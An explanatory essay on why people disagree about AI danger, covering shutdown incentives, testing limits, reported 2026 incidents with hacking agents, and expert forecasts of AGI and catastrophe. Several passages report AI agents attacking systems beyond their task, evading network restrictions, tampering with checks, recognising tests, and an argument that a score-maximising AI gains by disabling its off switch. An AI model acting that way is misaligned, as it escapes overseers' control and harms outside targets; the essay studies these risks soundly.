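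He calls the underlying claim the complexity of value. It holds that no short set of rules, or short computer program, captures what people care about. Arbital's *Complexity of value* claims that nobody could write out the philosopher William Frankena's list of things worth having for their own sake, which includes knowledge, beauty and friendship, in one page of code. Arbital accepts that nobody can prove this without first settling what makes anything valuable. LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value* makes the charge against doubters directly, saying that people often fail to notice how complicated their own values are and so expect a good future to be much easier to build than it is.

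The example doesn't fit today's AI well, though. If somebody asks a chatbot how to get their mother out of a burning building, it will tell them to call the fire brigade. AI companies train models on a vast amount of human writing and then on people's ratings of the answers, rather than writing out human values rule by rule, and the models pick up much of what people leave unsaid. A system that has learned from people will also tend to choose the methods people usually use, so it is more likely to call firefighters than to blow up the building.

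In a note added in 2024, Yudkowsky replied that the essay had always been about what people would have to make an AI want, not what it could understand. A model can know exactly what its user means and still pursue something else, because training rewards whatever the trainers measure. A programming agent that earns a reward when its code passes a set of checks may learn to tamper with the checks. METR investigated the July attack on Hugging Face and concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scorer worked. The complexity of value is therefore a good reason to worry about training AI to maximise a score, but a weak reason to expect AI to misread requests.

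### People can always switch it off

An AI system with a goal has a reason to resist shutdown even if it doesn't fear death, because it can't achieve anything while it is off. Suppose a system tries to get the highest score it can, and finishing a task earns 100 points. If nobody switches it off, it has a 90% chance of finishing, so its expected score is 90. A 20% chance that somebody will switch it off first lowers its expected score to 72. Disabling the switch would therefore raise its expected score by 18 points, whatever the task is.

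The designers could award points for shutting down quietly. If the award is below 90, the system still scores higher by disabling the switch, and if it is above 90, the system scores higher by getting somebody to press it, perhaps by misbehaving. Only an award of exactly 90 makes the system indifferent, and the right number changes with every task.

This calculation assumes a system that cares only about its score, but companies also train their models to obey. Steven Byrnes is more careful in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023). He expects an AI to escape human control for good if it is capable enough and its desire for some result is stronger than its habits of obedience. A doubter can reasonably deny that either condition will hold soon, but the argument does rule out the claim that "we can always just turn off our AIs".

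A switch also doesn't help until somebody knows there is a reason to press it. The attack on Hugging Face took place between 11 and 13 July 2026, and Hugging Face made it public on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. It then moved to contain them.

When an attacker misuses an AI, the attacker controls the off switch. Some companies publish their models for anyone to download and can't switch off the copies.

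### A system that has passed its tests is safe

Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 10,000 tasks. A company that tests it on 1,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If customers then give the model a million tasks a day, it will do something dangerous about 100 times a day.

Even that assumes the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Volkswagen once programmed diesel cars to detect an emissions test and run more cleanly until it was over, and regulators took years to find out. An AI model may learn to recognise a test during training, without anyone programming it to. Bengio and colleagues reported in early 2026 that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so testers could miss dangerous abilities.

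A more extreme version of the argument concerns takeover. *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* argues that researchers can simulate an opportunity to overthrow humanity, but can't be sure that an AI will treat a real one the same way. If their theory is wrong, they die and can't try again. This is a fair point about a one-off event, but no test result could answer it, which is a good reason not to rely on it too heavily. Companies can try again after smaller failures.

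Tests can also catch real problems, and a failed test is much stronger evidence than a passed one. Britain's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra in simulations before its release, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards turned off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Reuters reported that OpenAI then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

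### Why control may seem simpler than it is

People often think they understand how things work until they try to explain them. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their method:

1. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale for how well they understood something.
2. They rated their understanding of 48 items, such as a zip and a can opener.
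3. They wrote a step-by-step explanation of how four of the items worked.
4. They answered a question about each item that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again.

The ratings fell after people tried to explain the items. The illusion was stronger for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how it works. If so, someone who uses a chatbot every day may feel that she understands it. "Just switch it off" may then sound like a complete plan until she tries to explain who would notice the problem, how, and how soon.

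Nobody seems to have tested whether this illusion makes people think AI is safe. The nearest experiment was about cheating at school. In *ChatGPT and the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, Elsayed and Verheyen (2024) asked 170 students, none of them studying computer science, to rate how well they understood ChatGPT. Their average rating was 4.17 out of 7. They then asked 80 of the students to explain how ChatGPT works and gave the other 90 a university's warning against submitting ChatGPT's text as their own.

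Students who tried to explain ChatGPT lowered their ratings, as expected. About 36% of the explanations only described using it, such as asking it questions and getting answers. Students who read the warning raised their ratings, although the warning contained nothing about how ChatGPT works. Neither group became less willing to hand in ChatGPT's text or more likely to think that doing so was wrong.

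If doubts about AI danger work the same way, asking doubters to explain how people would control a powerful AI would make them less sure that they understood it, but no more worried. *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* provides some evidence against this. It reports that people took more moderate positions on government policies after explaining in detail how the policies would work, though not after listing reasons for their views. But "more moderate" could mean less confident in either direction, and people who are certain that AI will escape control may also struggle to explain each step of how it would.

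Byrnes offers a different explanation, also untested, in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*. He lists everyday intuitions that make warnings about AI sound strange, including the belief that kindness and deference come naturally. They do to most people, who have social instincts, but a machine will have these traits only if its training produces something similar to those instincts.

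### What happened in 2026

The Hugging Face attack happened while OpenAI was testing about 1,200 AI agents on hacking. OpenAI thought it had isolated the agents from one another, but METR found that they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had authorised, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

Other companies have had the same problem as OpenAI. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports break-ins going back to April, caused by badly set up tests. Anthropic disclosed a fourth hacking incident in September, and Meta and Google have disclosed similar cases. The break-ins at both OpenAI and Anthropic happened during testing, which doubters who rely on tests usually picture as sealed off.

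Then, on 1 September, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra a "Critical" rating for hacking, the highest level on the company's own scale of dangerous abilities. No earlier OpenAI model had received it. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers can use Astra's full abilities. The rating describes what Astra could do without safeguards and does not mean that it has done any harm.

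Astra is also evidence that AI can be dangerous before it reaches AGI. The ARC Prize Foundation declined to call it AGI, but OpenAI considers it dangerous enough to restrict. The evidence on biological weapons is less clear. In June, Anthropic judged that its Mythos 5 model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but had not crossed the company's threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons.

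None of this shows that AI is likely to cause human extinction. Killing everyone would be far harder than breaking into computer systems, as the agents did, and OpenAI contained its own agents once it knew what they had done.

The incidents also shouldn't change anyone's estimate of extinction by much. Suppose someone thought there was a 2% chance that AI would eventually cause extinction. She also thought that incidents like these were certain to happen first if AI was going to cause extinction, and 50% likely if it wasn't. After seeing them, she should raise her estimate from 2% to about 4%, which means she would still think extinction very unlikely. Someone who had assumed that AI never acts against its makers' intentions has much more to reconsider.

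### The case that people can keep control

The AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued in *AI is easy to control* (2023) that the chance of AI causing human extinction is only about 1%. They argued that developers have more control over an AI than parents have over a child. Developers can read and change every connection in a network, control everything it sees, reset its memory and repeat an experiment as often as they like. Parents can't see or adjust the inside of a child's brain and have to rely on rewards, punishments and setting an example, yet most children grow up to be reasonably decent. Belrose and Pope also think that training would tend to remove a secret plot, because the parts of the network used for plotting could be improving its performance instead.

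Byrnes replied that children turn out decent mostly because of evolution, which gives people innate drives to care what others think. He also pointed out that people can keep a secret desire for years without their brains erasing it. He said it might take researchers decades to explain in a satisfying way why a model answered "apple" rather than "banana", while aircraft engineers can usually explain an aeroplane's quirks quickly. *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* makes a similar objection. Pope replied that *Quick takes* missed the point, because developers can use direct access to a network to change its behaviour even if they don't understand how it works.

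Pope is right that companies can change how a model behaves, and they do it every day. But changing the behaviour they can see doesn't show how the model will behave in situations they haven't tried.

Much of the evidence that AI is easy to control comes from language models. If LeCun is right that language models are a dead end, people's ability to control them is little evidence that people could control whatever replaces them, which is a problem for some doubters. Byrnes makes this objection. He notes that a system that keeps learning as it works would be a different system after each experiment, so researchers couldn't simply reset it and repeat the experiment. If future AI is trained much as language models are now, he finds both the optimistic and the pessimistic arguments plausible.

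Byrnes's more basic objection is that people may not use a good method of control even if one exists. Some will want an AI that pursues profit or victory regardless of the harm, and a few will remove the safeguards just to see what happens. Belrose and Pope's 1% estimate also covers only extinction, not smaller disasters.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to spread through society gradually like earlier technologies, focus less on the model itself. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that people can manage an unreliable AI as they manage other unreliable things, by limiting what it can access, monitoring it and building in ways to stop it. They also want society to become more resilient, so that successful attacks do less damage. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the email is for marketing or fraud, so a good spam filter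 may prevent more harm than a more cautious model.

The events of 2026 support parts of this case. The agents attacked Hugging Face because ordinary safeguards failed, and people then contained them by ordinary means. But on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its controls, another of its agents got around restrictions on internet access during training, and the company stopped the run. Fixing safeguards after they fail may be good enough for hacking, where defenders can learn from each attack, but it is less reassuring for an engineered pandemic, where the first failure could kill millions.

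The most hopeful recent evidence is Anthropic's August 2026 report of progress in automating the repair of alignment failures, cases where a model doesn't behave as its makers intended. If repairs become fast and cheap, safety work has a better chance of keeping up with more capable models. But developers can repair only the failures they find. If a company detects and repairs 95 of every 100 failures, the remaining five are probably the hardest to detect, and repeating the same tests won't reveal them. Anthropic itself did not treat the problem as solved. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published the same month, it announced that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

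## How far apart are the forecasts, and what do they imply for one lifetime?

Current forecasts of when very capable AI will arrive range from 2027 to almost the end of the century, largely because forecasters are answering different questions. Even under a fairly late forecast, artificial general intelligence (AGI) can be more likely than not to arrive within the lifetime of someone who is 40 today. The same experts consider a global catastrophe caused by AI much less likely, though few put the chance at zero.

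### The dates

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Grace and colleagues reported the 2023 round. AI Impacts published the newest round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026, but the respondents answered in December 2024, before any of the leading models of 2026 existed. The Hungarian news site Portfolio gives the main results in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

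The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) answered questions about AGI more recently, in April and May 2026. The panel includes AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters.

| Who | Event | When they answered | Middle forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | An AI researcher that a company would rather rely on alone than on the best human team working without AI, if nobody deliberately slows down | 2026 | Probably 2027 |
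| LEAP superforecasters | AI completes eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time | April–May 2026 | 2028 |
| LEAP experts | The same | April–May 2026 | 2030 |
| AI Impacts' respondents | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | December 2024 | 2042 |
| LEAP superforecasters | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | April–May 2026 | 2047, if before 2100 |
| LEAP experts | The same | April–May 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 |
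| AI Impacts' respondents | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers | December 2024 | 2098 |

LEAP's median expert gives AGI only an 80% chance of arriving this century, so the expert's overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057, not 2050.

The leaders of AI companies tend to expect powerful AI much sooner. In LEAP's first report, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) noted that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of those leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence.

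The panel's members also disagree widely with one another. In 2025 they estimated the chance that by 2040 AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of unsolved problems in mathematics. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter of the experts put it at about 81% or higher, and another quarter put it at 30% or lower.

### Tasks and occupations

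The dates 2042 and 2098 in the table come from two groups of respondents to the same survey. AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents to answer a question about either tasks or occupations.

In the tasks question, which is about high-level machine intelligence, respondents are asked to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gives the example of being accepted as a jury member.

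The occupations question is about "full automation of labour", which is reached when, for every occupation, "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers" (as quoted by VentureBeat).

In 2023 the answers were 2047 and 2116, so the gap has since shrunk from 69 years to 56.

These dates are in the wrong order, because full automation of labour should come no later than high-level machine intelligence. Machines that can do every task can also do all the tasks that make up a surgeon's job. Slow adoption by hospitals and employers shouldn't explain the gap, since both questions are about what is feasible, though respondents may have thought about adoption anyway. Or perhaps they pictured something short, like translating a page, when they read "task", and a nurse's whole working life when they read "occupation". Portfolio reports that the researchers still don't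 know why the gap is so large.

Someone who is 40 in 2026 will be 56 in 2042, the tasks date, and 112 in 2098, the occupations date. A journalist could use the same survey to report accurately either that AI will probably outdo people at everything within 16 years or that hardly anyone now over 30 will live to see it.

The forecasts in the table span 71 years, from 2027 to 2098, but only 23 without the occupations question. Definitions therefore explain much of the spread, but they can't explain all of it. LEAP's definition of AGI leaves out physical work, requires success on only 90% of tasks and lets the AI cost up to five times as much as a person. In those respects it is easier to meet than "every task, more cheaply", yet LEAP's experts gave a later date. They were a different group of people, and they may also have allowed time for a company to put such a system on sale and for the panel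 to agree that it counts.

Differences in wording between surveys can also hide a change in opinion. The experts Müller and Bostrom surveyed in 2012 and 2013 gave a median of 2040 for a much easier standard, almost the same year as AI Impacts' newest date for tasks. AI Impacts has kept its questions almost identical, and its date for tasks has moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024.

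LEAP also asked its experts about AI's effects instead of its abilities. On average, they gave a 24% chance that AI's impact by 2040 would be comparable to that of agriculture, and an 11% chance that it would be comparable to the rise of humans. The total, 35%, is well above the roughly 20% chance that the median expert gives AGI by 2039. Averages and medians aren't strictly comparable, but many experts seem to think AI could transform society before it meets the panel's definition of AGI.

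### AGI in the lifetime of a person aged 70, 40 or 20

LEAP's median expert gave several dates for AGI, assuming it comes before 2100. Multiplying each conditional chance by 80% gives a rough overall chance.

| Year | Chance of AGI by then, if it comes before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

According to current US life tables, people live on average about 15 more years at age 70, 40 more years at age 40 and 59 more years at age 20. Counting from 2026, people of those ages would live on average until 2041, 2066 and 2085. The third column below gives the chance of AGI by those years, assuming it rises evenly between the dates above.

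But many people die well before or after the average age of death. About one 40-year-old in seven dies before 65 and would miss an AGI that arrived in 2060. The last column accounts for this by weighting the chance of AGI arriving in each period by the share of people who would still be alive.

| Age in 2026 | Average life ends | Chance of AGI by then | Chance of living to see AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
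| 70 | 2041 | 24% | About 25% |
| 40 | 2066 | 61% | About 57% |
| 20 | 2085 | 71% | About 70% |

LEAP's 2050 forecast for AGI implies that a 40-year-old will probably live to see it. Only the 70-year-old can take the forecast as a reason to expect not to see AGI. A newspaper could still report it as "Experts don't expect AGI until 2050", which would sound sceptical next to the AI Futures Project's 2027.

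The result for the 40-year-old could easily change. If the median expert had given AGI a 70% instead of an 80% chance of arriving this century, her chance of seeing it would be about 50%.

Multiplying group medians also gives only an approximate result, because the median answer to each question may come from a different person. Suppose three panelists put the chance of AGI arriving before 2100 at 60%, 80% and 100%. Assuming it does, they put the chance of it arriving by 2050 at 50%, 30% and 70%, respectively. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the panelists' overall chances for 2050 are 30%, 24% and 70%, with a median of 30%.

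The panel also forecast when most of its members would *agree* that AGI exists, which might happen years after AGI arrives, or before it does if people are too easily impressed. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its report in response to critics who objected to an earlier question that similarly asked forecasters to predict other people's opinions. The life tables assume that death rates stay as they are. If medicine improves, with or without AI's help, all three people have a better chance of living to see AGI.

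### Odds of a catastrophe

AGI might do no great harm, so in May and June 2026 LEAP asked separately about catastrophes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the results and defines a global catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years, or over 800 million people today.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports how four leading AI models answered a similar question and cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects the odds that three other AI researchers have given.

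| Who | Outcome | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts (median) | AI causes a global catastrophe | 2030 | 0.3% |
| | | 2050 | 2% |
| | | 2100 | 5% |
| Four AI models (median) | AI causes a global catastrophe | 2030 | 0.47% |
| | | 2050 | 6% |
| | | 2100 | 12.3% |
| AI Impacts' respondents, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | None | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
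| AI Impacts' respondents, 2024 | The same | None | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Extinction | Next few decades | 25% |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment | Extinction | Next decade | Over 10% |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Extinction | None | About 50% |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | Extinction | Three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | 70% |

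If LEAP's odds rise evenly between its forecast dates, the chance of an AI catastrophe within an average remaining life is about 1% for the 70-year-old, 3% for the 40-year-old and 4% for the 20-year-old. By these forecasts, a 40-year-old who doubts that AI will kill a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people, in her lifetime is very probably right, even though she will probably live to see AGI. But a 3% chance of that many deaths is still a serious risk.

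The odds also depend on how fast AI improves. The median expert gives a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 if AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030, and a 2% chance if it is only a capable assistant by then.

#### Smaller disasters

LEAP's experts think a much smaller disaster is likely. They give a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 a single AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, and superforecasters give 70%. If such an event happens, the experts give even odds that it comes by 2035, which makes the overall chance by that year about 31%. They most often expect it to come from an AI error in critical infrastructure or from a cyberattack. This threshold is far below mass harm, since an accident that killed 50 people would count.

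Experts in another study gave much higher odds of catastrophe. The University of Queensland (2026) reports that they judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to have catastrophic results if nobody acts to reduce risk over the next five years. Catastrophic meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights.

LEAP's median expert gives only about a 16% chance, by 2031, of an event that kills 50 people or costs $100 billion. That is hard to reconcile with the other study's estimate that 18 of the 24 risks each have a better than 10% chance of doing at least that much financial damage in about the same time. The estimates differ partly because the other study assumed no action, while LEAP's experts could expect governments and companies to respond. According to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*,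 a summary of the other study, only five risks stayed above 10% when its 272 experts assumed that people would take practical measures against them. LEAP also asked about single events, while some of the 24 risks, such as unemployment, could do $100 billion of damage gradually.

#### How far to trust the extinction figures

AI Impacts asked respondents how likely future AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, but the mean rose by only about two percentage points. People tend to answer with round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%. Researchers probably became more worried, but by less than the doubled median suggests.

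They also disagree widely. Hanania notes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the 2024 answers were 1% or lower and a quarter were 25% or higher.

This version of the question had no deadline in either round. AI Impacts gave the rest of its respondents two other versions, one of which covered only the next hundred years. In 2023 the median for every version was 5% or 10%, so allowing unlimited time doesn't seem to have raised the answers much.

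Only 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part, and about 10% in 2024. Müller and Bostrom had a 31% response rate overall, but the rate was 10% among the Greek AI researchers they asked and 65% among people at AGI conferences they had helped organise. If worried researchers are more likely to answer these surveys, the results will exaggerate how worried the field is.

Self-selection can make a very large difference. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that attendees at a Harvard event on the subject gave an average of 50.5% on nearly the same question before the event.

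AI Impacts' *FAQ*, written by the survey's leader, argues that this kind of bias is small. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and respondents were paid. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit in annoyance at the questions about extinction. The best evidence comes from respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of very advanced AI. Their median estimate was also 5%, so people already worried about AI can't have produced that figure on their own.

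But an answer from someone who has barely thought about a question may be little more than a guess. The check also covers only the 2023 survey, and the response rate has fallen since. Portfolio adds that the 2024 survey probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less in the places where AI Impacts finds its respondents. If the three researchers in the table are typical of those companies, which is doubtful, the survey understates how worried people there are.

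People can think extinction is unlikely and still want a slowdown. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI.

Individual researchers' figures are harder to interpret than survey medians, and they attract attention because they are high. Williams's 70% applies only if nobody regulates AI or coordinates a slowdown, so his overall figure could be far lower. Deadlines can also change in news coverage. Hubinger wrote "within the next decade", which means by about 2036. The Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes him correctly in the body, but the summary at the top has "this decade", which would end about six years sooner.

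Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade did not seem unreasonable. He added that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). The columnist Tim Harford goes further in *The problem with P(doom)* (2026), where he describes giving a p(doom) as making up a number.

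Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments relying on such numbers. In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that people trust published probabilities because most come from a tested method, but estimates of the risk of extinction from AI don't come from one. Narayanan advises LEAP and thinks its work is valuable, so he isn't against forecasting in general.

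The AI models' forecasts don't solve this problem. One model has matched superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, but success on questions whose answers are now known doesn't show that a model can reliably estimate the chance of something that has never happened. The four models' forecasts also differed, putting the chance of a catastrophe by 2050 anywhere from 1.5% to 7.5%.

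*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) reports that when the institute brought worried specialists together with sceptical forecasters, the specialists put the odds of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put them at 0.12%. Both groups had the same deadline, so different dates can't explain why the specialists' figure was more than 160 times the sceptics'.

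## Why do well-informed observers disagree about the danger?

Well-informed people can differ more than a hundredfold over how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, even when they are estimating the chance of the same event by the same date. Two studies brought such people together for weeks or months to find out why, and neither closed the gap. Both sides mostly expect very capable AI this century. They disagree about how far it will then surpass people, what it would try to do, and how much to trust an argument about something that has never happened.

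### Paying people to persuade one another

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to the institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part, about half of them superforecasters and the rest experts. They worked in teams and made forecasts in four stages about threats such as AI, engineered diseases and nuclear war. They could win money for accurate forecasts and persuasive explanations. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that the tournament was meant to produce good estimates by combining the experts' knowledge of the subjects with the superforecasters' skill at prediction.

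The median AI expert gave AI a 3% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave it 0.38%. For extinction from any cause, the medians were 6% for experts and 1% for superforecasters. Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

Some of the reasons were mundane. In comments under the announcement, one participant recalled that feedback often took more than a week, and by then they had forgotten the question. Another doubted that a comment thread could change anyone's mind on such complicated subjects. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The experts were also an unusual group, since about 42% had been to a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of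 the superforecasters.

Participants who gave high odds for AI tended to give high odds for diseases and nuclear weapons too, so part of their disagreement may have had little to do with AI.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when nobody can soon prove them wrong. They found that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and overestimated how worried everyone else was. The first finding could also arise without bias, because someone who expects the danger to come from much more powerful AI in the 2040s should make ordinary forecasts for 2024. Nobody could soon prove the sceptics' long-range forecasts wrong either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term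 Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters did about equally well overall on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025.

### Eight weeks on a single question

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with fewer people and more time, in a study reported in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction by AI at under 1%. They also recruited 11 worried specialists, whom they expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and other effective altruists recommended the specialists.

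The sceptics began by reading a series of essays on why this century may be the most important in history. Participants then debated on a private forum. Every two weeks, each of them had a call with someone from the other side and tried to summarise that person's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median specialist spent 31.

The question was whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. A disaster that killed half of humanity would not count if the survivors rebuilt.

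The researchers chose participants because they disagreed, so the size of the gap can't show how divided experts are in general. The gap's persistence is more informative. The specialists' median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six specialists lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed the change to new government and public interest in AI after the release of GPT-4, not to anything a sceptic had said.

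The disagreement was not simply a misunderstanding either. When the researchers asked for the best arguments on each side, the specialists' summary of the sceptical case closely matched the sceptics' own, and vice versa. The researchers allow that there may be a deeper understanding that takes longer than eight weeks to develop.

### The search for cruxes

A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's mind about a larger one. The researchers and participants proposed about 250 cruxes that would have an answer by 2030, and the researchers turned the most promising into forecasting questions. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event it described was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if that event happened. The table shows some of the events that would have most changed each group's estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe. The sceptics'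 median estimate of that risk started at 0.1% and the specialists' at 25%.

| Event by 2030 | Group | Chance of the event | Risk of catastrophe if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI changes or heavily influences an election result on its own | Sceptics | 0.4% | 1.5% |
| AIs kill large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events | Sceptics | 0.2% | 1.3% |
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | Sceptics | 1% | 1% |
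| Two major powers are at war for at least a year | Specialists | 11.5% | 40% |
| At least three of five named safety researchers halve their own estimates | Specialists | 20% | 6% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to the alignment problem | Specialists | 5% | 2% |

Even if AIs had killed large numbers of people twice, the median sceptic would have put the chance of an existential catastrophe at little more than 1%. This is partly because the term was strictly defined, and partly because the sceptics expected people to respond well to early disasters.

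Specialists and sceptics would change their estimates in response to different evidence. A theoretical solution to the alignment problem (how to make an AI pursue the goals its makers intend) would nearly remove the specialists' worry but leave the median sceptic's estimate unchanged. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered the question about safety researchers changing their minds said they would ignore such a change. For each group, the most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds.

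The best crux for bringing the two sides together was whether testers would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a sceptic at 0.2% and a specialist at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 points. If testers found these abilities, the specialist would rise to 30.5% and the sceptic would barely move, so the gap would grow to about 30 points. If testers had not found them by 2030, the specialist would fall to 19.4% and the gap would shrink to about 19 points. The pair's combined forecasts give a 22% chance that testers find the abilities, so the two should expect a gap of between 21 and 22 points in 2030, only about 5% smaller than at the start.

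Part of the reason is that a person's estimate today should equal the average of the estimates she expects to hold later, so a sceptic whose estimate is 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that it will ever reach 1%. The study also examined each question separately, and several surprises together might change people's estimates much more.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 met only part of the test in that crux, because OpenAI's agents did not show that they could evade shutdown. Another question that ranked high for the sceptics fits the events more closely. It was whether a developer would try to disable or destroy one of its own expensive AI systems after the system had sought power, which included hacking on its own initiative. OpenAI has since stopped a training run and shelved a release, which arguably falls short of disabling a system. The sceptics answered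 in 2023, and asking them again would show whether the events of 2026 have changed their views.

### Is the real disagreement about timing?

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* defines "powerful AI" as AI that outperforms people mentally in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The median sceptic gave it a 90% chance of arriving by 2100, and the median specialist gave it 88%. These forecasts rule out the simplest version of the idea that the two groups agree on how dangerous powerful AI would be and differ only on when it will arrive.

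Dividing each group's estimated risk of catastrophe by these figures gives the rough risk if powerful AI arrives, about 23% for the specialists and 0.13% for the sceptics. Timing alone would explain the difference only if the sceptics gave powerful AI about a 0.5% chance of arriving by 2100.

Timing could still matter. Two people can both give powerful AI a 90% chance of arriving by 2100 even if one expects it in 2035 and the other in 2090. The second leaves only ten years before 2100 for anything to go wrong. The groups also disagreed about what would follow. Asked when AI would displace humans as "the primary force that determines what happens in the future", the specialists gave a median year of 2045 and the sceptics gave 2450, with three of the 11 sceptics saying it would never happen.

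The two groups were as far apart on economic growth. The specialists gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, several times faster than it grows now. The sceptics gave 2%, and their highest forecast was below the specialists' lowest. The disagreement seems to go beyond timing, because faster growth wouldn't have alarmed most of the sceptics. Four said it wouldn't change their estimate of the risk, and two said it would lower their estimate.

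The researchers also asked about a longer list of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population, and average human well-being below 4 out of 10.

| When the bad outcome happens | Specialists (median) | Sceptics (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

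(The columns don't add up to 100% because each figure is a separate median.)

Over a thousand years the two sides nearly agree. The specialists think the danger is concentrated in this century, while the sceptics spread it over the next ten. Broadening the outcome from existential catastrophe to the longer list of bad outcomes contributed as much to this agreement as extending the deadline. Even before 2100, the specialists' figure for the longer list is less than five times the sceptics', compared with more than 160 times for existential catastrophe, although the gap in percentage points grew from 20 to 27. Humanity survives in nearly all the bad futures that the sceptics expect this century.

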